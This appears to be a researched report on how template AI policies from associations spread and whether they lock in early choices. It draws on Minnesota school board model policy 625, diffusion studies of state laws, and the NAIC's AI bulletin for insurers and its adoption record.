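# How model AI policies issued by associations spread, and whether they lock in early choices

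## What template policies are and what lock-in would mean

A template policy is a policy text that an organisation offers for others to adopt whole or adapt. Many issuers call it a model policy or a sample policy. Over the past three years, American associations of cities, school boards, insurance regulators and teachers have published template policies on artificial intelligence. Most set rules on who may use which tools, with what data, and who is responsible for the result.

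The Minnesota School Boards Association's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a typical template policy. It is number 625 in a series of model policies for the state's school districts, the local public bodies that run schools under a board. The fourteen-page text begins with two blank lines for the dates on which a board adopts and revises it. Its rules are fairly detailed. Children up to grade 5 may encounter AI only through a teacher, and an investigation into cheating may not rest on AI-detection software alone. Staff follow a "Human-AI-Human" model, in which a person starts the task and a person is responsible for the outcome. The superintendent, who is the district's chief administrator, appoints an AI Committee of teachers, staff, students, parents and residents to draft a plan and procedures for the board to approve. In bracketed notes, the drafters suggest that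 districts too small to staff a committee share the work with neighbouring districts, a regional cooperative or a vendor.

The Minnesota School Boards Association's launch notice, *Model Policy on Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describes the policy as "not intended to be prescriptive". Boards may adopt, revise or delete any provision, and the association expects to update the policy as technology and law change. The company Quantum Bridge Solutions volunteered a companion manual of sample procedures, and the association planned a webinar for 10 March 2026 to explain both documents to schools.

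Another template in the same series, MSBA/MASA's *Development, Adoption, and Implementation of Policies* (1995, last revised in 2026), sets out the steps from there to a vote (MASA is the state's association of school administrators). The board puts the proposed policy on the agenda of two meetings, distributes the text and hears public comment at both. It votes at a later meeting, where a simple majority is enough. Once adopted, the policy has "the force and effect of law for the school district", and the board should review it at least once every three years. No statute requires this procedure, so a board may follow a different one.

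Centennial, a district north of Minneapolis, took about three months to adopt a policy based on the template. An advisory group there held two working sessions over the winter with Quantum Bridge Solutions. By the board's discussion on 1 June, staff had cut a thirteen-page draft down to general rules and left out the procedures, according to the slides for that session, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The board adopted the shorter text, ISD 12's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on 15 June. It no longer includes the AI Committee, and the superintendent or a designee approves the tools. Owatonna Public Schools' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is dated 26 May, almost three weeks earlier. Independent School District No. 622, in the suburbs of St Paul, was still reviewing the template in April, according to its *Proposed Policy Revisions* (2026),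 and listed it for adoption only in August, in *Proposed Policy Revisions/Adoptions* (2026).

### Who issues templates

Intermediary associations, such as the Minnesota School Boards Association, stand between lawmakers and those who must apply rules. Four kinds of these associations have issued AI templates.

Associations of governments write model AI policies for cities, counties and agencies, and associations of school boards write them for districts. The League of Minnesota Cities (2026) offers its members a model policy and encourages them to regularly review whatever they adopt. The GovAI Coalition's *AI Policy Template* (2025), one of a set for public agencies, has the word "Agency" in brackets wherever a name belongs. The New Jersey School Boards Association invites boards to "adopt or adapt" its model policy 6142.11. GovTech's *Montana School Boards Gradually Adopt AI Guidelines*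 (2026) reported that Montana's association released "boilerplate" language in autumn 2025, and that districts in Missoula, Florence and Stevensville were still deciding the following June how much of it to take.

The best-known association of regulators in this field is the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members are the state officials who supervise insurers. In its December 2023 AI bulletin, the NAIC reminded insurers that existing law covers decisions made with AI (National Law Review, *State Regulators Address Insurer's Use of AI*, 2024).

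The last kind is the professional association, such as a bar association or a teachers' union. The National Education Association, the largest American teachers' union, published its *Sample School Board Policy on AI Issues* in 2025. The type of association affects how a template spreads, because a school boards association writes for its own members, who can vote the text through, while a teachers' union writes for its members' employers and has to persuade or bargain. The Massachusetts Teachers Association's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech Campaign Toolkit* (2026) therefore combines its sample district policy with contract language and draft resolutions for a moratorium on student-facing AI. The union wants AI kept out of public education until people fully understand its risks, which makes its policy a rival template, meaning one that takes a different line from the dominant template.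 Another is the *Student-First AI Policy* from the Parabola Center, an advocacy group, under which a district would demand independent evidence of safety, privacy and efficacy before any AI product reached students.

State education departments also issue templates. As government agencies, they don't meet the definition of an intermediary association, but their templates work in much the same way and compete for adoption by the same boards.

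### What force a template has

A template has no legal force until someone with authority adopts it, and then it has only as much force as that adopter can give it. When a school board adopts Policy 625, for example, the policy binds that district's staff and students.

Guidance explains, advises and sometimes lists questions, and unlike a model policy, it can be followed without a vote to adopt it. California has both kinds of document. *Release of Model Policy* (Thurmond, 2026), the state superintendent's letter to schools, presents the model policy as a "ready-to-adapt template" that complements the department's 2025 guidance, and adds that compliance is not mandatory.

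A model law is a draft for legislatures or regulators, which are far fewer and far more powerful than school boards. Like a template, it has no legal force before adoption; a research guide from Lewis & Clark Law School notes that uniform laws and model acts become law only when a state legislature passes them. But issuers commit more to a model law than to a template. Under the procedure in NAIC (2023), the subject must call for a national minimum standard or for uniformity among states. The text must then win a two-thirds vote, first in the responsible committee and then among the members. Commissioners who vote yes commit resources to getting it enacted in their own states, and the goal is adoption by a majority of states within three years, with as few changes as possible. When a subject doesn't meet that requirement, the regulators can instead write a guideline, which is a recommended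 practice. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts legislation for the American states, uses the label "Model" more loosely. In a passage quoted in Capitol Weekly's *Micheli Files*, the commission applies it to acts that can substantially achieve their purposes even if some states adopt only part of them. Most AI templates are closer in spirit to these acts than to the insurance regulators' model laws.

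A statute binds the people it covers whether or not they vote for it. It can also override a template, as the Minnesota association warns in its launch notice, which notes that later legislation may supersede Policy 625. Some statutes create an adoption mandate, which requires an organisation to have an AI policy by a set date but leaves much or all of the content open. According to the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *AI in Education* (2025), Ohio's public schools had to adopt a formal AI policy by 1 July 2026 but could choose whether to use the department's model text. The Nebraska Department of Education's *State Board of Education Model Policies* (2026) defines model policies as templates that boards use to develop policies the legislature requires.

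### Spread, likeness and lock-in

Diffusion is the spread of a policy from one government or organisation to others over time. Gilardi (2012), in *Transnational diffusion*, a survey of the research, adds the condition that the decisions depend on one another, so that one body acts partly because of what others have done. The number of adopters often follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off as few bodies remain. Coverage is how far up that curve a template has come, measured as the share of potential adopters that have adopted it. The count should exclude bodies that wrote their own rules. For example, Red Wing Public Schools' *Responsible and Ethical Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* does not count towards the template's coverage, because it had its first reading in September 2025, months before Policy 625 existed.

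Text reuse means that several policies contain the same or nearly the same wording, and researchers usually measure it by counting shared word sequences. The draft of Lakeview School District's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is an almost pure example, with long stretches of the template repeated word for word and the board's existing Technology Committee in place of the AI Committee. Reuse also remains visible where a district edits heavily. Centennial deleted the committee and the "AI Use Plan" that the committee was to write, but its adopted policy still requires the district to tell parents about significant changes to the AI Use Plan, which no other clause mentions.

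Convergence means that policies become more alike, and it can happen in wording, in topics or in rules. Policies can converge in one of these without converging in the others. Owatonna kept the template's rule against basing an investigation on detection software alone, while Centennial took much of its wording from the same template but left that rule out. A computer comparison of the two texts would show that they are similar, even though they might treat a student accused of cheating quite differently. The same thing happens among national governments. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the twenty had become more alike in the institutions they use to govern AI, but that ten of them had no binding provision.

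Fast spread is therefore poor evidence of convergence. At least five Minnesota districts produced a Policy 625 called "Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence" in 2026, either as a draft or as an adopted text. St. Cloud Area School District's draft, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), shares some definitions with the template and cites it among the legal references, but most of the rest is the district's own: twelve commitments, a clause protecting the "productive struggle" of learning, and a statement that nothing in the policy requires anyone to use AI. Independent School District No. 622's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* also opens with a purpose the district wrote itself. A tally of policy numbers would count all five districts as adopters. *Convergence more or less* (Klingler-Vidra and Schleifer, 2014), a review of research on other subjects, similarly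 concludes that full convergence is not a likely result of diffusion.

Convergence is premature when policies settle on one approach before there is evidence about which approach works. It would be premature, for example, if most Minnesota boards copied the template's age bands (kindergarten to grade 5, grades 6 to 8, and grades 9 to 12) before anyone had compared them with other cut-offs, even if the bands later proved sensible.

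Lock-in is the stronger claim that an early choice persists because changing it costs too much, even when a better choice is known. For a policy, this switching cost is the money, time and risk involved in replacing it. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* (1995), a short essay on the standard keyboard layout, describes the simplest form as the cost of obtaining, installing and learning to use something new. For a school board, the equivalents are meetings, legal advice, retraining and sometimes contracts. A district that adopts Policy 625 whole must write vendor agreements with risk tiers that match the policy's categories of AI tool, so changing the categories later could mean revising those agreements. Other causes can add to the switching cost, such as increasing returns, where a choice becomes more attractive as more bodies make it.

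Policies can converge without locking in. Suppose every Minnesota board adopted Policy 625 word for word, the association rewrote it a year later, and every board adopted the new version within a few months. The boards would have identical policies before and after the change, and no board would be stuck with the old version. A district could also be stuck with a policy unlike any other district's.

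A choice that lasts is not always a mistake. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three cases in which early events shape later ones. In the first, the early choice is as good as any other, so keeping it does no harm. In the second, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known that at the time. In the third, people keep an inferior choice even though they could know better and changing it would be worth the money and effort. The third case sets a demanding standard for claims that AI templates lock in bad rules, because it requires a better rule that boards could have known about.

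### The dispute over templates

The argument for templates is that a small public body can do little alone. At a committee meeting of the Illinois State Board of Education (2025), a state representative named Rashid agreed that hundreds of school districts should not have to work out how to handle AI by themselves. The NJSBA warns that without a policy, teachers may unknowingly expose sensitive information and students may unintentionally break academic honesty rules. The argument against templates is that they can fix an untested choice in place across many bodies at once. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), a paper on AI governance, warns that early interventions can set systems on courses that are hard to correct through later regulation. It recommends that policymakers treat every policy as provisional and plan for revision and rollback from the start. Large bodies can reverse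 their policies. New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest American school districts, had allowed students to use generative AI but imposed moratoriums in September 2026 after local campaigns.

A template helps a small district that has nobody to draft an AI policy, but that district may also have nobody to notice when the template goes out of date. Much then depends on whether the association updates it. Minnesota's association revises its series after each legislative session, and the lists sent to District 622's board in April and August 2026 contain about three dozen updates in total. But most of those updates follow a change in the law, and nothing comparable alerts an association when a rule is lawful but works badly.

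### Four tests

Whether AI templates lock in early choices is an empirical question, and four measurements bear on it.

1. How many bodies adopt the template? With low coverage, even a bad template does limited damage, and plenty of other approaches remain in use for comparison.
2. How alike are the adopted texts? Shared wording is easy to measure, but the rules matter more, and a comparison that stops at wording can mislead in either direction.
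3. What does a change cost? A vote at the end of three meetings is cheap. Retraining a workforce or reopening contracts is not, and the cost depends on how much an adopter has built on the text.
4. Do changes happen? Both the association's template and the adopters' copies count here, and so does the size of the change. By August 2026 the Minnesota association had already altered Policy 625, but the only alteration in District 622's list is a new cross-reference to another policy.

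The fourth measurement can only be made after enough time has passed. Policy 625 was about nine months old in December 2026, and a board that adopted it in June and follows the association's three-year cycle does not have to review it until 2029. An unrevised copy from 2026 is therefore weak evidence of lock-in, while one from 2023 is somewhat better evidence if someone can name a better rule that the board passed over.

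## What earlier research found about how model rules spread

Model AI policies are too new to have much history, so most of what researchers know about how model rules spread comes from studies of older subjects such as smoking bans, insurance and company law. These studies distinguish the reasons one government copies another and estimate how much each one matters.

### Why governments copy one another

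Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, traced how three kinds of smoking restriction spread through the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000, and distinguished four mechanisms. Learning means that officials adopt a policy because it has worked elsewhere. Competition means that they weigh how their neighbours' choices affect the local economy, and may not ban smoking in restaurants, for instance, if diners can drive to the next town. Imitation means that they copy a leading city because they want theirs to resemble it, whatever the policy achieves. Coercion means that a higher government pushes them to act by attaching conditions to money or passing a law that overrides local ones.

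Learning and imitation are easy to confuse because both end with one city adopting another's rule. Shipan and Volden illustrate the difference with children. A child who avoids a stove after seeing somebody burn a hand on it has learned from the consequences, while a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did is only imitating him.

*The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000), a sociology paper first published in 1983, describes a further mechanism, professional norms. People who share a training and belong to the same associations come to agree on what a competent organisation does, so their organisations grow alike. A superintendent who recommends the state association's AI policy because well-run districts have one is following a norm, even if no other district has results to learn from yet.

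One model insurance law spread to most of the country through coercion. The NAIC, the insurance commissioners' association, amended its model law on reinsurance (insurance for insurers) to satisfy US agreements with the European Union and the United Kingdom, and states that failed to conform risked a federal override. Mayer Brown's *States Continue Adoption of Amended Credit for Reinsurance Models* (2022) reports that 46 jurisdictions had enacted the amended law by early January 2022, but only 26 of them had also adopted the accompanying regulation. In August, Mayer Brown (2022) reported that both texts would become an NAIC accreditation standard on 1 September, enforced from the following January.

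Company law is the usual example of competition between states. States earn fees from the companies registered with them, and a company may register in a state where it does little business, so a state with outdated rules can lose registrations. Romano (2005) mapped how corporate law reforms spread from state to state and judged that this state experimentation had for the most part worked reasonably well. School boards probably face little of this pressure over AI, since few families choose a district for its AI policy.

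Learning and imitation are harder to establish, because they depend on what officials had in mind. *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Hansen, Jansa and Gray, 2018) compares two "safe haven" laws, under which a parent can hand over an infant to the authorities. Indiana's 2000 law repeats much of the wording of a 1999 Texas law, but its drafters changed the age limit and protected the identity of the person leaving the child. They had to read the text to revise it, which fits learning. In Missouri, legislators passed a bill that cited the wrong federal statute, a mistake copied from a model bill by the American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes bills with state legislators and corporate funders. The governor vetoed the bill. This looks more like imitation, although lawmakers short of time may copy a text without wanting to resemble anyone.

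The spread of the NAIC's Health Maintenance Organization Model Act fits an explanation based on professional norms. Health maintenance organisations (HMOs) are insurers that provide care through networks of doctors and hospitals. Federal law set standards only for HMOs that chose to operate under it and left most other regulation to the states. Many states nonetheless based their HMO laws on the model act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Managed Health Care*, and some treated it as a minimum and set stricter requirements.

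### Measuring spread year by year

Most of these mechanisms leave a similar trace: once some governments have a rule, others become more likely to adopt it. To tell them apart, researchers usually turn to event history analysis. They list every government that could adopt the rule, and for each year they give a row to each government still without it, marked 1 if it adopts that year and 0 if it doesn't. A government that adopts drops off the list, because it can no longer adopt for the first time. The researchers then fit an equation to the rows, most often a logit:

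log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁ × traits + b₂ × neighbours + b₃ × ties

Here p is the probability that a government without the rule adopts it this year, and p / (1 − p) is that probability expressed as odds. The constant a sets the starting level. *Traits* are features of the government itself, such as income or population, *neighbours* is adoption by nearby governments, and *ties* are links to the association that wrote the rule. The researchers estimate each coefficient b from the data.

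Suppose, with invented numbers, that *ties* is 1 for a state whose insurance commissioner helped to draft a model law and 0 for every other state, and that b₃ is 0.7. Because e^0.7 is about 2, the tie roughly doubles the odds of adoption. A state with a 5% chance of adopting in a given year has odds of 1 to 19. Doubling them gives 2 to 19, or a chance of about 9.5%. If these yearly chances stayed the same for ten years, about 40% of the states without the tie would adopt the law, compared with about 63% of the states with it.

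Shipan and Volden used one or two variables to represent each mechanism. The table gives their results from testing the mechanisms one at a time.

| Mechanism | What stood for it in the data | Change in a city's odds of adopting |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Share of the state's population already living under another city's restriction | Up 49% for ten more percentage points |
| Competition | Population of cities within ten miles that lack the restriction, relative to the city's own | Down 33% for an increase of one standard deviation |
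| Imitation | The nearest larger city in the state already has the restriction | About three times as high |
| Coercion | The state has its own law on the subject | Down 26% |
| Coercion | The state forbids or limits local laws | Down 94% |

In one model that included all four mechanisms, having a larger neighbour with the restriction multiplied a city's odds of adopting it by only about 1.6, because much of what had looked like imitation was learning from other cities. The effect of imitation also faded quickly. When Shipan and Volden used the neighbour's position two years earlier, it shrank by almost half, while the effects of learning and competition shrank by less than a quarter.

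A larger neighbour's example had more influence on smaller cities. It raised the odds of adoption by 59% for a city of 50,000 people and by 34% for a city of 500,000, and the effect disappeared at about 1.2 million. Larger cities responded more to the spread of a law across the state, which Shipan and Volden attribute to their bigger and more professional governments. Many of the towns and school districts that receive AI templates have far fewer than 50,000 people, the smallest size in the study. If the pattern continues below that size, they are the most likely to copy a neighbour without examining the policy.

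The learning result needs some caution because Shipan and Volden measured the opportunity to learn, meaning how many people already lived under smoking laws, and had no record of whether officials looked at the effects. They argue that this was a fair substitute in this case, because health research had shown that the laws worked and cities rarely repealed them. AI policies have no comparable evidence behind them. A school board that counts how many others have adopted a template learns that it is popular, and perhaps that nobody has regretted adopting it yet.

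### What ties to an association add

For templates, the most interesting variable is the adopter's link to the association that issues them. Steven Balla estimated its effect in *Interstate Professional Associations and the Diffusion of Policy Innovations* (2001), an event history analysis of the HMO Model Act. Every state's insurance commissioner belongs to the NAIC, so membership could not explain why some states adopted the act before others. Balla looked at participation instead, and found that states whose commissioner sat on the NAIC committee responsible for HMOs were more likely to adopt the act than other states.

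Committee work may have encouraged adoption, since a commissioner who has worked on a text knows it well, can explain it to legislators at home and has some pride in it. But a commissioner who already wanted an HMO law also had good reason to seek a seat on that committee, so the seat may only have reflected existing interest. Event history analysis cannot fully separate these explanations.

Alexander, Grace and Luo (2025), in *The market for model laws*, widened the question from one act to 197 NAIC model laws. That breadth matters because many diffusion studies start from a law known to have spread, so they cannot show what holds a law back. Hardly any state had adopted some of the NAIC's models, according to Le Moyne College's *Faculty Research Spotlight* (2021) on Luo's earlier work. Alexander and colleagues used an algorithm to reconstruct a network from the pattern of adoptions, and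 found the NAIC at its centre, with an influence that grew over time.

States were more likely to adopt a model law if it was simple, if it differed from their existing law, if the NAIC required it for accreditation, or if the NAIC had recently amended it. Through accreditation, the NAIC certifies that a state's insurance department meets common standards, so states face peer pressure to adopt a required model in addition to any merits the model has. School boards associations have no similar programme for AI policies, and the nearest equivalent is a legislature's mandate to adopt a policy.

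The preference for models unlike existing law makes sense if a state gains little from enacting what it already has. It also suggests that templates spread best where they fill a gap, as AI templates did for districts with no AI rules. The NAIC's AI bulletin restates existing law for insurers, so it did not fill such a gap, but a commissioner can issue a bulletin without waiting for the legislature.

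The finding on recent amendments is the most relevant to lock-in. If states are more likely to adopt a model that the association has just revised, then revision is worthwhile and an old text need not stay in place forever. But an association is likely to amend the models its members are already asking about, so some of the extra adoptions might have happened anyway.

Alexander and colleagues found that states followed both their geographic and their ideological neighbours. The law itself also mattered, but states' internal characteristics had no significant effect.

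### From neighbours to party allies

The relative influence of geography and politics on the spread of state laws has changed since the middle of the last century. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, tracked 602 laws across the 48 contiguous states from the 1950s to 2020. For each state that had not yet adopted a law, they compared the number of adopters among the 15 nearest states with the number expected by chance. If 16 states have adopted a law and five of them are among the nearest 15, the measure is close to 0, because chance predicts about five. If ten of them are, the measure is almost 1. They built the same measure for states with similar populations and economies, states that vote alike and states under the same party's control, so they could compare the coefficients directly.

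| Adoption by states that are... | 1970s | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| nearby | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| similar in presidential voting | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| under the same party's full control | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

Nearby states still matter, but party control now matters more. In the 2010s, a state without a given law had roughly a 5% chance of adopting it in any year. That chance rose to about 9% when the earlier adopters were concentrated among states controlled by the same party (a coefficient of 0.64). For states where the two parties shared power, adoption by other divided states did not predict whether they would adopt the law.

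DellaVigna and Kim tested whether this happened because the electorates of Republican and Democratic states had grown further apart. When they added surveys of voters' policy views and data on migration between states, the coefficient on similar voting for the 2000s and 2010s fell from 0.41 to 0.29, but the coefficient on party control barely moved, from 0.58 to 0.55. They also found that since 1990, when one party has won the governorship and both legislative chambers, the yearly chance of adopting a law that leans its way, compared with one that leans the other way, has risen by about two percentage points. Between 1950 and 1989, such a switch made no difference.

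Not every law follows this pattern. States expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, largely along party lines after 2014, even though the states that held out had more residents who stood to benefit. The Uniform Transfers to Minors Act, a model law from the Uniform Law Commission, spread in no clear pattern. An AI template could spread along party lines or not, depending on whether the parties take sides on it. DellaVigna and Kim leave open whether the partisan trend has reached city governments. They list organisations that supply "copy-and-paste" legislation among the trend's possible causes.

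### Which legislatures copy the text

In the studies above, a state that copies a model law word for word usually counts the same as one that rewrites it. Hansen and colleagues instead compared the wording of nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread between 1982 and 2014, scoring each bill from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched the most similar earlier law. Since only states that adopt a policy have a text to score, the researchers first modelled which states adopted and then how much those states copied.

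Legislatures with short sessions, few staff and low pay copied more. Predicted similarity was about 21 points lower for California's legislature, the most professional by the most common index, than for New Hampshire's, the least professional. With a second index, the gap was 14 points. Money for staff seemed to matter more than pay or session length, but that result was not statistically significant in a more cautious model, and Hansen and colleagues call it suggestive. Where an interest group had circulated a model bill, similarity was about nine points higher. Late adopters also copied more than early ones, as if states had settled on a common text after a period of experiment.

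As with the Minnesota policies, similar wording can hide an important change. Oklahoma's 2011 "stand your ground" law scored 88 for similarity to Florida's 2005 law, but it extended legal protection to people who use deadly force at work.

The link between limited resources and copying also depended on how complex the subject was. Hansen and Jansa (2021), in *Complexity, Resources and Text Borrowing in State Legislatures*, extended the work to 18 policies. They again found that poorly resourced legislatures copied more on average, but on complex policies they rewrote the text about as much as well-resourced ones did. Small bodies therefore do not always copy, and AI may be a subject on which they make an effort, as Centennial did.

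### What adoption records leave out

Most of this research records whether and when a government adopted a rule, but seldom whether the rule was good. DellaVigna and Kim could not observe how well most of their 602 laws worked. They did look at a smaller set that economists had already evaluated, and found that party politics had come to play a larger part in the spread of both effective and ineffective laws, so wide adoption is weak evidence that a law is good.

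There is a little evidence that copying itself does harm. In an interview for Route Fifty's *The Problem With Copycat Legislation* (2022), Joshua Jansa described research on laws meant to increase organ donor registration, in which heavier copying went with "about a 12% reduction in success". He added that having the policy at all gives a state most of the benefit, which may matter more to a district choosing between a copied AI policy and none. The comparison may also overstate the harm of copying, because the states that copy most may have less capable administrations, which would get weaker results even from laws they wrote themselves.

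The method also misses later revisions and repeals, because a government leaves the data as soon as it adopts. The main database behind DellaVigna and Kim's study does not record repeals, on the grounds that they are rare. Lock-in would make repeals rare, but they would also be rare if the laws worked well or everybody had forgotten them.

Governments that copy a common source can also look as if they are copying one another. In a summary of their research published by the London School of Economics (LSE, 2015), Garrett and Jansa looked at two policies for which interest groups had written model bills, and reported that state legislators tended to draw on those bills rather than on other states' experiments. If two neighbouring states each copied the same model bill a year apart, an event history analysis would appear to show one influencing the other. This error is more likely with AI templates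 because an association sends the same text to all its members at once. For example, the dates of the five Minnesota versions of Policy 625 do not show whether any of those districts looked at the others.

Nearly all of these studies also concern laws, mostly state laws, but an AI template usually becomes the internal policy of a town or school district. A school board can adopt a policy by its own vote, while a bill usually has to get past two chambers and a governor, with lobbyists and parties involved at every stage. Shipan and Volden's study of cities comes closest, but a smoking ordinance binds every restaurant in town, and restaurant owners object. A district's AI policy affects fewer outsiders, so a board may find a template easier to adopt and to replace. It may also find the policy easier to forget, since fewer outsiders will complain when the rules are out of date.

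## Templates that restate existing law: insurance regulators, bar associations and medical boards

A state insurance commissioner can issue an AI template by signing a letter. The NAIC, the insurance commissioners' association, adopted its model bulletin on insurers' use of AI on 4 December 2023. Hilton reported last-minute arguments before the vote in Orlando (*Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'*, 2023). Alaska issued the bulletin about eight weeks later, and by the end of 2025 another 23 states and the District of Columbia had issued it. Bar associations and medical boards have also applied existing duties to AI, but the spread of their guidance is harder to measure.

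### What the bulletin expects of insurers

The model text in NAIC (2023) is a letter from a commissioner to every insurer licensed in the state, with blanks for the state's name, the date and the relevant statutes. The commissioner reminds insurers that insurance law covers any decision that affects consumers, whatever tools the insurer used to make it. At a minimum, these decisions must not be inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious or unfairly discriminatory.

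The commissioner then expects each insurer to write and maintain an "AIS Program" for its AI systems. Senior managers who answer to the board should run it. It should cover every stage of the business, from marketing and pricing to claims and fraud detection, and every stage of a system's life, from design to retirement. Insurers should keep an inventory of their predictive models, test them on data not used to develop them, monitor them for declining performance, and tell consumers when AI is in use. They should apply the same care to systems they buy, if possible through contracts that let them audit the vendor.

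The controls should be proportionate to the risk. An insurer weighs, among other things, how much harm a wrong decision could do to a consumer and how much a person is involved in the final decision. A tool that drafts advertising copy would need far less oversight than one that rejects claims.

The bulletin ends with a list of what examiners may request, including the written program, the model inventory, the origin of the data, test results and vendor contracts. Insurers can expect these requests whether or not they have a program.

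### Why a commissioner needs no new statute

The bulletin rests on five kinds of existing state law, covering unfair trade practices, unfair claims handling, corporate governance disclosure, property and casualty rates, and the examination of insurers' conduct. If an insurer's model sets car insurance premiums from customers' shopping records, for example, the state's rating law already forbids rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory, just as it would if an actuary had set them. Announcing in a bulletin how the department will apply such laws is an ordinary part of a commissioner's job.

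All five laws are older NAIC models, and the drafters left a space beside each for the state's own citation. The bulletin could probably spread quickly because states had already enacted most of the laws it relies on.

Under the NAIC bulletin, insurers "must" comply with the statutes but are only "expected" to have an AIS Program, and they may show compliance by other means. An insurer without a program is therefore not automatically breaking the law, but it will have little to show an examiner who is looking into a complaint about an algorithm. The law firm Quarles accordingly advises insurers to meet the bulletin as best practice. Its *Nearly Half of States Have Now Adopted NAIC Model Bulletin* (2025) calls the text "prescriptive", although the NAIC disclaims any aim of prescribing specific practices.

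Commissioners also adopted the NAIC template in modest legal forms. NAIC (2026) lists Nebraska's version as a guidance document, Virginia's as an administrative letter, Washington's as a technical assistance advisory and Hawaii's as a memorandum.

### The adoption curve

The list is current as of 1 May 2026, and the table groups the adoptions by date. The last column counts the 50 states and the District of Columbia, leaving out jurisdictions that had already adopted, as in event history analysis. Five territories are also NAIC members, but none is on the list.

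| Period | New adopters | Total | Share of the remaining jurisdictions that adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar 2024 | Alaska, New Hampshire, Nevada, Connecticut, Vermont, Illinois, Rhode Island | 7 | 14% |
| Apr–Jun 2024 | Pennsylvania, Kentucky, Maryland, Washington, District of Columbia, Nebraska | 13 | 14% |
| Jul–Sep 2024 | Virginia, Arkansas, Michigan, West Virginia | 17 | 11% |
| Oct–Dec 2024 | Iowa, Oklahoma, Massachusetts, North Carolina | 21 | 12% |
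| Jan–Mar 2025 | Delaware, New Jersey, Wisconsin | 24 | 10% |
| Apr–Sep 2025 | None | 24 | 0% |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | Hawaii | 25 | 4% |
| Jan–Apr 2026 | None | 25 | 0% |

Half of the 25 had adopted by 11 June 2024, when Nebraska became the thirteenth, just over six months after the NAIC's vote. Law firms' counts from the time agree with the list. Carlton Fields' *A Bird's-Eye View of the Current Standings of AI Guidance and Requirements* (2024) has 17 adopters in August 2024, and Quarles has 24 in March 2025. But Quarles dates Nebraska's adoption to February 2024 and Rhode Island's to March 2025. Rhode Island numbered its bulletin 2024-03, so the NAIC's date for that state is almost certainly right. An earlier date for Nebraska would only move the halfway point to May.

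States adopted fastest in the first quarter, when there were hardly any earlier adopters to follow, so the curve lacks the S shape that usually appears when governments learn from or imitate one another. This pattern would be expected if the states were responding to the NAIC, which gave all of them the same text on the same day.

Adoption slowed more than the shrinking pool of candidates can explain. In each of the first five quarters, between 10% and 14% of the remaining jurisdictions adopted. At that rate, ten or eleven more would have adopted between April 2025 and March 2026, but only Hawaii did. That left coverage at 49% of the states and the District, or 45% if the territories are included.

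Four states had their own rules or guidance, and 22 had neither these nor the bulletin. One likely reason is that the most interested commissioners acted early and the rest saw little to gain, since commissioners can examine an insurer's algorithm under existing statutes without issuing the bulletin.

Politics may have played some part, since 18 of the 22 states voted for Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. But 12 of the 25 adopters also voted for him, including Alaska, Oklahoma and West Virginia, so the bulletin did not split the states along party lines the way Medicaid expansion did.

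The NAIC may also have given the remaining states a reason to wait. On 12 May 2025, less than two months after Wisconsin became the 24th adopter, the NAIC's working group on AI asked for comments on a possible model law, according to Mondaq (2025). A commissioner who expected a stronger text might well have put off adopting the bulletin. The timing fits, but these 22 states had already waited more than a year, so the request can explain only part of the pause.

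Taking part in the NAIC's work on AI seems to have made no difference to whether states adopted its bulletin, although Balla found that participation did matter for the HMO Model Act. The minutes in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) list 39 states that attended the working group's meeting in August 2026. Nineteen of them had adopted the bulletin, as had six of the 12 jurisdictions that did not attend, about half of each group. Attendance in 2026 is a crude measure of who helped draft the text in 2023, and so many states attended that it doesn't distinguish the enthusiasts from the rest. Still, the parent committee's chair in 2026 was Florida's commissioner, and Florida is not on the list of adopters.

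The AI bulletin spread much faster than a comparable model law. The NAIC adopted its Insurance Data Security Model Law in 2017, and by April 2026, 28 jurisdictions had passed versions of its section on reporting cyberattacks, according to the NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* (2026). The bulletin reached nearly the same number in two years. Legislatures also changed the reporting rules enough that the NAIC plans an online form to capture the variations, whereas Quarles found that states adopted the bulletin with "little to no material changes". Because the bulletin creates no new duties, states have less to argue about and less reason to rewrite it.

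### The states with their own rules

The NAIC lists California, Colorado, New York and Texas separately. All except New York had acted before the bulletin existed, so calling them holdouts is a little misleading.

Texas's September 2020 bulletin holds insurers responsible for the accuracy of the data they use in pricing, underwriting and claims, even when another company supplied the data. California's June 2022 bulletin responds to allegations of racial bias and unfair discrimination in the industry. Like the NAIC's bulletin, both apply existing law to a new practice, but neither sets out a full governance program.

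New York's insurance department issued Circular Letter No. 7 in July 2024, when 13 jurisdictions had already adopted the NAIC's bulletin. The letter covers only underwriting and pricing, but it goes further than the bulletin on discrimination. Under the letter, insurers should test whether a system has a disproportionate effect on a protected group. If it does, they should look for a legitimate explanation, and then for a less discriminatory way to achieve the same end. The bulletin encourages testing for bias but leaves the method to the insurer.

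California is still deciding whether to add safeguards, standards or guidance on insurers' use of AI. Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reported that the state's insurance department would decide after a survey and a public workshop. The survey asked how insurers use and govern AI, with answers due on 30 December. The workshop, on 15 December, was to cover human oversight, fairness and responsibility for vendors' technology, among other subjects. If the department writes new rules, it can draw on several years of other states' experience with the bulletin, which the early adopters did not have.

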